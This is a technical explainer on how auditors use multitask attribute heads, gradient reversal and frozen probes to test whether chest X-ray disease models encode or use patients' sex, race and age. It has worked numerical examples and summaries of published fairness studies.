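# Multitask learning as a test of whether a network's representation carries protected attributes, and its limits

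## What it means for a network to carry a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, age or race, on which law or professional ethics restricts unequal treatment. Neural networks built for another purpose, such as finding disease in chest X-rays, often carry information about these attributes in their internal features, even though their developers neither supplied the attributes as inputs nor trained the networks to predict them. Researchers can study this with multitask learning, which trains one network to make several predictions at once. They add outputs that predict the attribute, train them jointly with the disease output, and compare the result with a network trained on disease alone. Most of the direct evidence comes from medical imaging, where large public collections of X-rays record each patient's sex and age. Two of these collections,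 CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, also include race.

### Backbone, representation and heads

Take a network that looks for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. The X-ray enters as a grid of pixel values, x. Most of the network, its backbone f, passes those values through many layers and turns them into a list of numbers called the representation, h = f(x). In DenseNet-121, the image network that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained on both collections, h has 1,024 numbers. A small output layer, the main head g, gives each number a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

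g(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w, b and the backbone's weights together until the scores come close to the labels in the training data.

Researchers cannot read "fluid" or "female" directly off any single number in h. To find out whether h contains the patient's sex, they add an attribute head k, which takes the same h as input and predicts sex using its own weights. Training k with the backbone fixed shows what an existing representation contains. If researchers instead train k, g and f together, the attribute labels help shape the representation. In both cases, a good prediction from k is evidence only about h, because the main head may give no weight to the features that k relies on.

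### Scores, thresholds and error rates

To turn scores into decisions for a clinic, someone picks a threshold, and the system flags every film that scores at or above it. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of films with fluid that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of films without fluid that it flags. The table gives invented counts for two groups of patients and a head that produces only four different scores.

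| Films | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, fluid | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 of 100 |
| Group A, no fluid | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 of 100 |
| Group B, fluid | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 of 100 |
| Group B, no fluid | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 of 100 |

The system finds 60% of the effusions in group A and 90% in group B, and it raises false alarms on 10% of the clear films in group A and 40% in group B. By these rates, it treats the two groups very differently.

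The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures performance without a threshold. It is the probability that a random film with fluid scores higher than a random film without it (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024); 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Group A has 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The film with fluid scores higher in 7,200 of them and ties in 2,100, and a tie counts half, so the AUROC is (7,200 + 1,050) / 10,000 = 0.825. Group B has the same AUROC because its scores are group A's moved up one step, which leaves the ranking within the group unchanged. Using a threshold of 0.7 for group B alone would give it group A's error rates without retraining.

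This is close to what happens in practice. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared race groups within each of two hospitals for 117 chest X-ray models. No model showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC. But the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 films without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6.

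The label determines which error is harmful. Many chest X-ray models also have an output for "no finding", where a false positive means that the model classifies a sick patient as healthy. On this label in MIMIC-CXR, Glocker and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.85 for both White and Black patients, but at the shared threshold the false positive rate was 0.19 for White patients and 0.25 for Black patients.

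### Encoding, use and subgroup gaps

Much confusion in this field comes from conflating encoding, use and subgroup gaps. A network encodes the attribute if a head can predict it from h. It uses the attribute if its main output changes when the attribute information in h changes and everything else stays fixed. It has a subgroup gap if its errors or AUROC differ between groups. A simplified network shows how one of these can occur without another. Suppose h has only two numbers, where h₁ measures how much fluid-like shadow the film shows and h₂ is 1 for women and 0 for men.

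*Encoding without use.* The main head gives h₁ a weight of 1 and h₂ a weight of 0. An attribute head recovers sex perfectly, yet switching h₂ from 0 to 1 does not change the fluid score. Real networks can come close to this. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied foundation models, which are large networks trained once for reuse on many tasks. They predicted sex from the models' frozen features with an AUROC of 0.942. When they subtracted from each feature the part that sex linearly predicts and retrained the disease heads, the AUROC for disease fell by less than 0.001. Their test covers only linear use, since a small non-linear network could still recover sex from what remained.

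A network can use a protected attribute without producing a gap in error rates between subgroups. Suppose breast tissue obscures part of the lung base, so that the same amount of fluid gives an h₁ one unit lower in women, and the main head computes h₁ + h₂. The output depends on sex, because switching h₂ changes the score by one unit. But the error rates are equal, because h₂ cancels the deficit in h₁. Without the sex information, the system would miss more effusions in women. Glocker and colleagues cite work in the fairness literature where a fair model needs group information in this way.

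True positive rates can differ between groups even when the network neither uses nor encodes race. Suppose h contains only h₁, and h₁ has the same distribution in Black and White patients, so that no head can recover race from it. Each group has 1,000 test films, 200 of them with fluid. In each group, the system flags 160 of those 200 and 80 of the 800 clear ones, for a true positive rate of 0.80. Now suppose the labelling software wrongly marks 50 random clear films of Black patients as effusions. The system will have flagged about 5 of those 50, so the measured true positive rate for Black patients drops to about 165 out of 250, or 0.66, although the network has not changed. A gap can also have other causes; for example, a disease may look different in one group or be harder to see.

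Across nine foundation models, Kim and colleagues found an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between the best and worst of four race categories, while removing linearly encoded information about race lowered AUROC by 0.0015. Some of the 0.069 gap is probably noise because, as Lotfinia and colleagues note, the difference between the best and worst groups comes out above zero even when true performance is equal across groups. The average AUROCs for the four categories in Kim's data were much closer together, all between 0.752 and 0.767.

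The main head can use the attribute only if h encodes it, because h is the head's only input. If h contains no trace of the attribute, the head cannot be using it, but even a strong trace does not show that the head uses it.

### Correlation and the shortcut

The worry about encoding has a sound basis, which is that attributes and diseases often go together in the training data. Suppose 60% of the older patients in a training set have an effusion and 20% of the younger ones do. If the film shows fluid in the same way at every age, the best possible prediction from film and age together follows from Bayes' rule:

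log-odds of fluid = log-likelihood ratio from the film + log-odds of fluid at that age.

Suppose a film shows a faint shadow that is equally likely with and without fluid. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the first term is zero and the score depends only on age. The score is 0.60 for an older patient and 0.20 for a younger one, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the same shadow only in the older patient. A network that can read age from the film lowers its training error by learning this second term, and nothing in ordinary training discourages it. In a clinic where 40% of both age groups have effusions, the right score would be 0.40 for both, so the learned age term produces false alarms in older patients and missed effusions in younger ones.

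*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of such failures. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them does well on cows in pasture but fails on cows on a beach. The paper's medical example has the same structure as the age term above. A pneumonia detector identified the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It reached reasonable accuracy while learning little about pneumonia.

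A protected attribute can serve as a shortcut only if it correlates with the label and can be inferred from the image. How well it can be inferred varies a good deal. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for classifiers trained to recognise group membership across eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute. Even when both conditions hold, the network may not use the shortcut, so *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it.

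Age also makes shortcuts hard to define, because many diseases are more common in older people, and a model may be right to take this into account. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore count an effect of the attribute as a shortcut only if it worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. They leave the user to decide how much improvement is considerable. The label "shortcut" is thus partly a judgement about what a clinic should accept, and two auditors with the same measurements could disagree on it.

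### How the question arose

The debate took its present form when Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. They treated race as a social and legal construct, not a biological one, which makes it more surprising that an X-ray can reveal it. They concluded that medical models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They inferred this from their own result and disparities that other researchers had already reported, and did not measure any new disparity themselves.

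Glocker and colleagues replied that finding race in the features does not show that the prediction layer uses it, and Brown and colleagues reached the same view through experiments on age. The opposing view still has supporters. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three radiologists to judge race from 480 chest X-rays, who did only slightly better than chance. A linear head on a frozen foundation model reached an AUROC of 0.78 for Black patients. Yang and colleagues suggested that this encoding could explain why the model more often called sick patients from some groups healthy. They found both the encoding and the missed diagnoses in the same model, which is consistent with that explanation but does not test it.

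Two studies from 2026 that intervened on the features found different effects on age gaps. Kim and colleagues removed age together with two heart conditions, and the AUROC gaps by age did not narrow. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased linear traces of sex, race and age, and the age gaps in missed disease shrank. Both results can be right because AUROC measures ranking, while missed disease is an error at a threshold.

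### The order of work in an audit

Auditors first choose the attribute and the kind of gap between groups that matters for the patients concerned. Brown and colleagues advise them to consult clinicians and patient groups at this point. The auditors then count how often the disease label occurs in each group of the training set, to see where a model could use the attribute as a shortcut for predicting the disease.

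Next they train the model on the main task alone, fix one threshold, and measure AUROC and both error rates for each group on patients who were not in the training data. It is worth repeating the measurements on a test set resampled so that the groups match in age and disease rate. When Glocker and colleagues did this with CheXpert, the differences in error rates for "no finding" disappeared, which suggests that they came mainly from the make-up of the test set.

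The auditors introduce attribute heads only after this. They freeze the backbone and train a head to predict the attribute. If the head does no better than chance, there is little reason to continue. If it does better, they train a multitask model and compare its representation and errors with those of the single-task model. Last, they strengthen or weaken the encoding during training, or erase the attribute from the finished features, and check whether the main output and the subgroup gap change. These interventions take the most computation. For each version of their dataset, Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 strengths of the attribute signal.

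## How to add attribute heads and train them with the main task

Multitask models predate their use in audits. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, added outputs to neural networks because the extra labels could improve the main prediction. In one example, he used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to rank them by risk of death, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. Thirty-five lab results would have helped, but hospitals usually obtain them only after admission, too late for that decision. Caruana therefore made the lab results outputs instead of inputs. The network had to predict them along with the risk during training, but anyone using the finished network could ignore them. It made roughly 5–10% fewer errors than a network trained on risk alone.

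The gain came from the layers that the outputs share. Training adds together the changes to the shared weights that each output's errors produce, so a feature that forms for one task becomes available to the others. Caruana trained one network on 120 artificial tasks and found that related tasks shared more hidden units, although the training data did not indicate which tasks were related. An audit relies on the same mechanism, with predicting sex or race as the extra task.

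### The joint loss and the backbone update

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For a yes-or-no label y and a predicted probability p, the usual choice is cross-entropy:

ℓ(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Averaging this over the films gives L_main for the disease label and L_attr for the attribute label. The joint loss is

L = L_main + λL_attr,

where λ sets how much the attribute counts. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, gives for each weight the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. If θ stands for the backbone's weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the backbone's update is

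θ ← θ − η(∇L_main + λ∇L_attr).

Each head is trained only on its own loss, without λ. If φ denotes the attribute head's weights, the update is φ ← φ − η∇L_attr, so this head always learns to predict the attribute as well as it can from the current representation h.

Keeping λ out of the head's update matters most when λ is negative. If a programmer minimised a joint loss with a negative λ over all the weights at once, the attribute head would learn to label women as men and men as women. The backbone could still leave sex fully readable in h, because reversing the head's labels would give the correct ones.

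In software, the solution is a small layer between the backbone and the attribute head. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the version for negative λ in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The layer has no weights of its own, and someone sets λ by hand. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Pass a batch of films through the backbone to obtain h.
2. Feed h to the main head and compute L_main. Feed the same h through the extra layer, which leaves it unchanged, to the attribute head, and compute L_attr.
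3. Work backwards from both losses and update each head with its own gradient.
4. When the gradient of L_attr reaches the extra layer on its way back, multiply it by λ. Add the result to the gradient of L_main and update the backbone.

### One weight under three values of λ

If a backbone weight has a main gradient of 0.4 and an attribute gradient of −0.3, lowering the weight would improve the disease prediction, and raising it would improve the attribute prediction. With η = 0.1, the step is −0.1 × (0.4 − 0.3λ). Multiplying the step by each gradient gives the approximate change in each loss.

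| λ | Step | Change in main loss | Change in attribute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.004 | +0.003 |
| 0 | −0.04 | −0.016 | +0.012 |
| −1 | −0.07 | −0.028 | +0.021 |

At λ = 1, the gradients from the two tasks nearly cancel, so the weight hardly moves. At λ = 0, it moves as it would in a single-task model. At λ = −1, the attribute's gradient changes sign, so the weight moves further than at λ = 0 in the direction that makes the attribute harder to predict.

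For this weight, reversal speeds up learning of the disease because the two tasks' gradients have opposite signs. For many other weights, the signs match. If the attribute gradient here were +0.3, the steps would be −0.07, −0.04 and −0.01, so reversal would slow the learning of a feature that helps with both tasks. Hiding an attribute can therefore reduce accuracy on the disease.

### What each range of λ does

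When λ is zero, the attribute head measures the representation without changing the backbone. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They trained a network with 15 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then gave it a second set of crescents, rotated by 35 degrees. They also trained a second head to tell which set a point came from, but blocked its gradient from reaching the hidden units. Most of these units roughly captured the rotation, although nothing had trained them to do so. When the researchers reversed the gradient and let it through, the two most common patterns among the units disappeared.

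A positive λ strengthens the encoding because it trains the backbone to produce features that make the attribute easier to predict. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) calls a model with a sex or age head trained this way "reinforcing" and compares it with an adversarial model, which is trained to make the attribute harder to predict.

A negative λ gives gradient reversal, which weakens the encoding. Ganin and colleagues developed it for networks that learn from labelled images of one kind but must work on unlabelled images of another. Their second head predicted which kind an image was, and reversal pushed the backbone towards features that look the same in both. Fairness researchers use the same method with a head that predicts the patient's sex instead. The formulas of Ganin and colleagues already have a minus sign in front of λ, so their positive values correspond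 to negative ones here.

Reversal is a contest between the head and the backbone, and it can go wrong early in training, when the head still guesses and its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raised the strength of reversal gradually, following

strength = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The strength is 0 at first, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. They applied this schedule only to the backbone and let the head learn at full speed throughout. A recent recipe for chest X-rays is gentler. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, trained a pneumonia detector with a reversed sex head and raised the strength in a straight line from 0 to 0.45 over ten passes through the data.

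λ can affect only the layers that training is free to change. Haupt and colleagues started from a network trained on ordinary photographs, kept its backbone fixed at first, and later released only the upper layers. In the first phase, gradient scaling would have had no effect on the backbone whatever the value of λ.

### Where to attach the head and how large to make it

It is natural to attach the attribute head to the layer that the main head takes as input, because a head attached to an earlier layer could pick up traces of the attribute that never reach the disease output. Glocker and colleagues connected their sex and race heads to the same last layer of features as the disease head. Haupt and colleagues placed theirs where the disease and sex branches split.

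The main task should receive information only through this shared layer. Caruana sometimes got better results by giving the main task a small private hidden layer alongside the shared one, but this would defeat the purpose of an audit. A network under reversal could keep sex information in the private layer, where the attribute head has no access to it, and still use it to predict the disease.

When the backbone is too large to retrain, auditors can attach the attribute heads to a smaller network placed on top of it. *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development* describes an encoder that combines an existing foundation model's features from heart ultrasound videos into one representation of the whole examination. The adversarial heads for sex and race act on this encoder.

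The head's size also matters. A linear head, which only weights and adds the features, can find exactly what a linear main head could find, so the comparison between them is easy to interpret. Under reversal, however, a linear head trains the backbone to remove only linear traces of the attribute, and a non-linear main head could still use the rest. The theory behind the method of Ganin and colleagues therefore requires that the second head be able to represent every rule the main head can. For most of their image experiments, they used a head with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and described the choice as arbitrary. Haupt and colleagues used one hidden layer of 128 units.

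When λ is positive, a large head can learn to extract the attribute from a complicated encoding, so training does less to make the backbone encode it simply. A linear head is therefore better for strengthening the encoding, while a head at least as flexible as the main one is better for weakening it.

### Attributes, categories and units

Most datasets record sex as one of two values, so its head needs one output and the cross-entropy loss above. A head for race needs one output per category, and auditors usually score each category against all the others. Age is a number, so the head can predict it directly and train on the squared error, (true age − predicted age)². Brown and colleagues did this and reported the mean absolute error in years, which is easier to interpret than squared error.

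Dividing age into bands would let us use the same scores as for sex, but it discards information. A cut at 60 would separate patients aged 59 and 61 but group those aged 61 and 79 together.

With squared error, the size of the age gradient depends on the units. The gradient with respect to the predicted age is twice the error, so a prediction that is ten years out gives a gradient of 20. For cross-entropy, the corresponding gradient at the head's output, before conversion to a probability, never exceeds 1. With age in years, a λ of 1 would therefore let the age gradient overwhelm the disease gradient. Dividing age by its standard deviation, about 17 years in CheXpert, reduces the age gradient to about 1.2. Units also matter in any other loss that adds age and sex terms. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection*, for example, describes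 a model for heart tracings whose demographic loss is the squared error for age plus the cross-entropy for sex.

Several attributes can share a backbone, each with its own head and its own λ:

θ ← θ − η(∇L_main + λ_sex∇L_sex + λ_race∇L_race).

Glocker and colleagues trained disease, sex and race together, which saves computation and shows how the three are arranged in one representation. However, a change in the disease output then has more than one possible cause. Attributes also overlap in the data. In CheXpert, 49% of the scans of Black patients are of women, against 40% for White patients, and the Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than the White and Asian patients. A race head can therefore get some of its score by detecting age. Brown and colleagues trained with one attribute at a time and warned that training might not converge with combinations of attributes.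 One attribute per model is the safer design for testing the effect of λ.

### Missing, rare and wrong attribute labels

Patients whose attribute is unknown can stay in the training set. Each loss is averaged over the films that have the relevant label, so a film without a recorded race contributes to L_main but not to L_race. Ganin and colleagues trained this way throughout, with class labels for only half of each batch. They computed the main loss on that half and the second head's loss on the whole batch. However, labels may not be missing at random. If only one of two hospitals records race, the race head learns only from that hospital's films, and its score may not hold for the other hospital.

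A head also needs enough examples of each group. The skin-lesion study excluded its all-female and all-male training sets from the analysis of the sex head, because a head trained on only one sex cannot learn to separate the two. Rare groups cause a milder version of this problem. In CheXpert, 78% of scans come from White patients and 7% from Black patients, so a head that always predicts "White" is right 78% of the time. One remedy is to weight each group's loss by N/(2N_c), where N is the total number of scans and N_c is the number from that group. The heart-tracing model uses this formula for rare diagnoses. For race in CheXpert, it would give a Black patient's scan a weight of about 7.1 and a White patient's scan a weight of 0.64.

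Haupt and colleagues filled every batch with equal numbers of men with pneumonia, men without it, women with it and women without it. This helps the sex head, but it also removes the correlation between sex and pneumonia from the training data, which alone may change the disease predictions. They therefore also trained some models with only the balanced batches and others with only the reversed head. If an audit uses balanced batches, every model it compares needs to be trained on them.

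Wrong labels limit how high the attribute score can go. If men and women are equally common and 5% of the sex labels are wrong at random, a head that recognised every patient's true sex would reach an AUROC of only 0.95 against those labels. Random errors like these do limited damage to the rest of the network, and Caruana observed that noise in extra outputs often does less harm than noise in extra inputs. Systematic errors are worse because the head learns to reproduce them. The head also learns the category as recorded. Haupt and colleagues took sex from a two-valued field in the image files and point out that this field does not capture gender identity.

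### Loss weights and when to stop

λ has no natural unit. Its effect depends on the size of both losses, on the head and on the learning rate, so a value from one study means little in another. The usual answer is to try many values. The heart-ultrasound study varied its adversarial weight from 0 to 1, and Brown and colleagues chose values on both sides of zero. After each run, auditors should check that the encoding has in fact moved, since a λ that changes nothing in h cannot test anything.

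Caruana found that multitask training usually works best when all the tasks reach their best performance at about the same time. If the disease head finishes learning long before the attribute head has learned anything, the attribute has little chance to shape the features the disease head uses. An auditor could then mistake a slow attribute head for evidence that the attribute is irrelevant. To even out the timing, Caruana trained once with equal learning rates and then again with lower rates for the tasks that had learned fastest.

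He also recommended saving a separate copy of the network for each task, taken when it performs best on that task. That works for someone who wants the best predictor for each task, but an audit has to measure the disease score and the attribute score on the same weights. A simple rule is to stop training each model when its disease loss on the validation patients stops improving, and to take all the measurements from that copy.

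### Patients, splits and seeds

All scans of one patient belong in the same part of the data, whether training, validation or test. CheXpert has about three scans per patient in the sample Glocker and colleagues used, and MIMIC-CXR has more than four. Sex and recorded race are normally the same on every scan of a patient. If one scan is in the training set and another in the test set, a head could recognise the patient by an old fracture or a pacemaker and output the memorised label, which would inflate the attribute score. Glocker and colleagues split CheXpert by patient into 76,205 scans for training, 12,673 for validation and 38,240 for testing.

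The random seed sets the new heads' initial weights and the order of the training films. Different seeds give somewhat different networks, so a single run per setting cannot separate the effect of λ from chance. Haupt and colleagues used five seeds, as Brown and colleagues had done. The disease score is a poor guide to whether five is enough. The AUROC for pneumonia hardly varied across the five seeds of Haupt's baseline (0.854 ± 0.003), but Brown and colleagues found in simulated data that the encoding of an attribute could vary widely with the seed when the attribute and the outcome were about equally easy to detect.

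Using the same five seeds for every value of λ removes some of this noise, because each comparison starts from the same point. The skin-lesion study also drew new training, validation and test sets for each of its five seeds, with all models under one seed sharing a test set. Its results therefore reflect chance in the choice of patients as well as in the training. Averaging the predictions of all the seeds, as Haupt and colleagues did for their main results, gives a steadier detector but hides how much the runs vary, so an audit should also report the individual runs.

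### Which models to train for comparison

A joint model's results mean little without other models for comparison. All the models need the same backbone design, patients and stopping rule.

| Model | Labels that shape the backbone | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only | Disease | The model under audit |
| Attribute only | Attribute | The best attribute score to expect from this backbone and dataset |
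| Joint | Disease and attribute | The representation after the attribute labels have shaped it |
| Joint, shuffled | Disease and randomly reassigned attribute labels | The effect of having an extra output at all |

The attribute-only model's score is a reference for interpreting all the other attribute scores. Brown and colleagues found that a network trained only to predict age from chest X-rays had an average error of 6.4 years, while predicting the average age for every patient gave an average error of 13.6 years. Without these figures, a reader couldn't tell that an age error of 12 years in another model indicates almost no information about age.

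The shuffled model comes from Caruana. An extra output changes training even when its labels are meaningless, for instance by adding noise or by making the shared layers learn faster than the heads. To test whether such effects explained the benefit of multitask learning, he shuffled the extra labels at random among the cases and trained again. The benefit disappeared on every problem he tested, so it had come from the information in the labels. In an audit, if a shift in the disease output also appears with shuffled race labels, the information about race in the labels did not cause it.

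Even a real effect of the attribute labels does not show that the attribute and the disease are correlated. Caruana trained a network to compute a function of A + B and added a function of A − B as a second output. The two functions are practically uncorrelated when A and B are random. Adding the second output still lowered the average error on the first from 0.0648 to 0.0631 over 50 trials, because both require the network to compute A and B. Similarly, a sex head could improve a disease score by training the backbone to find the outline of the lungs.

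### Joint training changes what the auditors measure

Auditors want to know what the disease model has learned about sex or race, but training the backbone to predict those attributes changes what it learns. A high attribute score in the joint model therefore shows only that this type of network can encode the attribute when trained to do so, and the model trained on disease alone may not encode it.

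Caruana showed that joint training can change which solution a network reaches. He built two tasks with two possible solutions each. Networks trained on the first task alone reached solution A or B equally often, and networks trained on the second alone reached A or C. Networks trained on both usually reached A for both tasks, although they had enough capacity to keep the solutions separate. Someone who had seen only the jointly trained networks would have concluded that the first task leads to A, although networks trained on that task alone reach B half the time.

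The effect is large in chest X-rays. In experiments by Glocker and colleagues, the jointly trained model predicted race with an average AUROC about 0.17 higher than a new head trained on the frozen disease-only backbone. For sex, the difference was about 0.07. Reporting the joint model's score as a property of the disease detector would have greatly exaggerated what the detector encodes. Reporting a reversed model's score that way could understate it. A low attribute score from a reversed model shows that the network can detect disease while encoding little about the attribute, but the original detector may still encode a great deal about it.

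The remedy is to measure every backbone the same way after training. Auditors discard the original attribute head, freeze the backbone and train a new head of a fixed design on it. Brown and colleagues did this for every value of λ. Joint training is then the intervention that changes how much attribute information the backbone carries, and the new head measures that amount.

### Removing the head before deployment

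The disease score never passes through the attribute head, so deleting the head does not change any disease prediction. Leaving it in would give the hospital a system that estimates the race or sex of everyone scanned, including patients who chose not to state it. Brown and colleagues add attribute heads only to models they train for the audit, so the model in clinical use never has one. If an audit model is fairer and will replace the original, they advise removing its attribute head first to prevent misuse.

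Deleting the head does not remove the information from h. Anyone with access to the features and enough labelled films could train another head, and a model trained with a positive λ would make this easier. That is a good reason to keep such models out of clinics. The auditors should still keep a copy of each head in their own records. The skin-lesion study could not examine the attribute head of its adversarial model because the software it used did not provide the demographic predictions.

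## How to measure attribute information with a frozen network

A frozen probe is a new head that auditors train to predict the attribute from a finished network's features while the backbone's weights stay fixed. The attribute labels change only the probe, so its score reflects the representation that disease training produced. Auditors cannot get that score from a joint model, because its backbone has also learned from the attribute labels.

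### The procedure

1. Remove the main head from the trained disease model and fix every weight in the backbone. Some networks, including DenseNet-121, also keep running averages of their internal values. These need to stay fixed too, or the features will drift while the probe trains.
2. Pass every film through the backbone once and save its representation h with the patient's attribute label.
3. Train a new head on the saved features of the training patients.
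4. Use the validation patients to choose the head's settings, such as the penalty on large weights.
5. Compute the score on test patients whose films played no part in training the backbone or the probe.

The backbone runs only once per film, so a probe takes far less computation than a joint model. Auditors can repeat the probe with several seeds and on several backbones. They can also shuffle the attribute labels many times to see how often chance alone gives as good a score. Brown and colleagues ran this permutation test on linear age probes for three chest X-ray models, and all three probes beat chance (p < 0.0001).

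### The race probe on a disease model

The best-known use of this method is in *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early preprint version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues. Banerjee and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, removed its last layer, froze the rest and trained a new output layer to predict self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients, each measured against the other two groups. They repeated the test on a backbone trained to re-identify individual patients and got 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90, in the same order.

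They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race "and incorporate these cues in their decision making". The probe supports only the claim that the models learn such cues, because nobody measured whether the disease layer relied on the features the race layer had found. The 2022 journal version keeps a similar conclusion, but its main text relies on networks trained directly on race and does not report the probe.

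An AUROC of 0.86 is well above chance, but it needs a stronger comparison, because chance is a low bar for a representation of 1,024 numbers computed from a detailed chest image.

### What to compare a score with

An untrained backbone, with random weights, passes on much of what is in the image. If men's and women's chests differ in outline, the features it computes from their images will differ too. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how high this baseline can be in language processing. They trained linear probes to identify each word's part of speech from ELMo, a network that turns the words of a sentence into lists of numbers. The probes were right for 97.2% of words at ELMo's first layer and 96.6% at its second. When an untrained network replaced those layers, the accuracy was still 96.3%.

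A backbone trained on unrelated images, such as ordinary photographs, gives a second baseline. It has learned to detect edges, textures and shapes but nothing about disease. If a probe on this backbone scores as high as one on the disease model, training on disease labels added no attribute information. Glocker and colleagues included both kinds of backbone in their chest X-ray comparisons. The attribute-only model described earlier gives the upper reference score.

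The disease label itself can also reveal the attribute. Suppose half the patients are diseased, and 70% of the diseased and 30% of the healthy belong to group 1. Then 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 are diseased. Draw one patient from each group and rank them by a perfect disease prediction:

- With probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the patient from group 1 is diseased and the other is healthy, so the patient from group 1 scores higher.
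- With probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, both have the same status, and the tie counts half.

The AUROC for group membership is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, although the prediction contains nothing except disease.

Real disease predictions are imperfect, which lowers this baseline. If a model ranks diseased patients above healthy ones with an AUROC of A, and its scores depend on nothing else, they separate the groups with an AUROC of

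0.49A + 0.09(1 − A) + 0.21 = 0.30 + 0.40A.

For A = 0.85, this gives 0.64. A probe that scored 0.64 would not be evidence that the network encodes group membership beyond its link with disease.

In the large X-ray collections, this baseline is low for race. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race from the diagnostic labels alone and obtained AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.61 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.52 to 0.57 on CheXpert. At Emory University's hospital, adding age, sex and body size to the disease labels gave an AUROC of at most 0.65. The recorded diagnoses therefore cannot account for the 0.86 from the frozen disease model.

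A more direct check is to compute the probe's score separately among patients with the disease and among those without it. In the example above, if the representation contained only disease status, the probe would score 0.5 in both groups. If the probe still does well, it is using information besides the label, although that information could be disease severity if patients with one attribute value tend to be sicker when they reach the hospital.

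### Leakage in balanced data

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure called leakage, based on the label-only baseline. The study used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. A classifier given only the correct object labels guessed the gender of the person in the photograph with 67.7% accuracy, where chance was 50%. A second classifier, given only the output scores of an object-recognition network, reached 70.5%.

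This comparison understates the difference, because the network made many mistakes about objects, and random mistakes also destroy information about gender. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the network's predictions. Accuracy at predicting gender from these labels fell to 60.5%, so gender could be predicted from the network's outputs about 10 percentage points more accurately than its performance on objects would explain.

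They then removed photographs until each object appeared about equally often with men and with women. Predicting gender from the correct labels was now 53.2% accurate, barely above chance, but predicting it from the outputs of a network trained on the balanced photographs was still 63.2% accurate. They propose that balancing works only for things that have labels. For example, if children are unlabeled and appear more often with women and in cooking scenes, a network can associate children with cooking even when equal numbers of men and women cook.

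Part of the gap may arise because the second classifier received continuous scores, which can carry more detail about an image than the yes-or-no labels given to the first. Leakage also differs from a frozen probe's score because it measures the network's outputs instead of h. But the result still matters for audits because it shows that balancing the disease labels between groups does not guarantee that a network trained on them will stop encoding group membership.

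Unrecorded differences between patients can also raise a probe's score. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained to predict age, sex and race from heart ultrasound videos. The age and sex predictions held up at other institutions, but the race predictions were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the race predictions came from known differences in health between racial groups in large populations. Testing a probe at a second hospital can expose its dependence on such differences.

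### Placing a score between bounds

The two reference errors for age from Brown and colleagues, 13.6 years for guessing the average and 6.4 for a network trained directly on age, provide a scale for a probe's score. A linear probe on their frozen effusion backbone had an average error of 11.9 years, which covers this share of the range:

(13.6 − 11.9) / (13.6 − 6.4) = 1.7 / 7.2 ≈ 24%.

The probe error had a standard deviation of 0.47 years across seeds. One standard deviation either way moves the share to 17% or 30%. The link between age and effusion explains little of that share, because patients with effusion were on average only about three years older than the rest, a difference that can account for little more than 1% of the variance in age.

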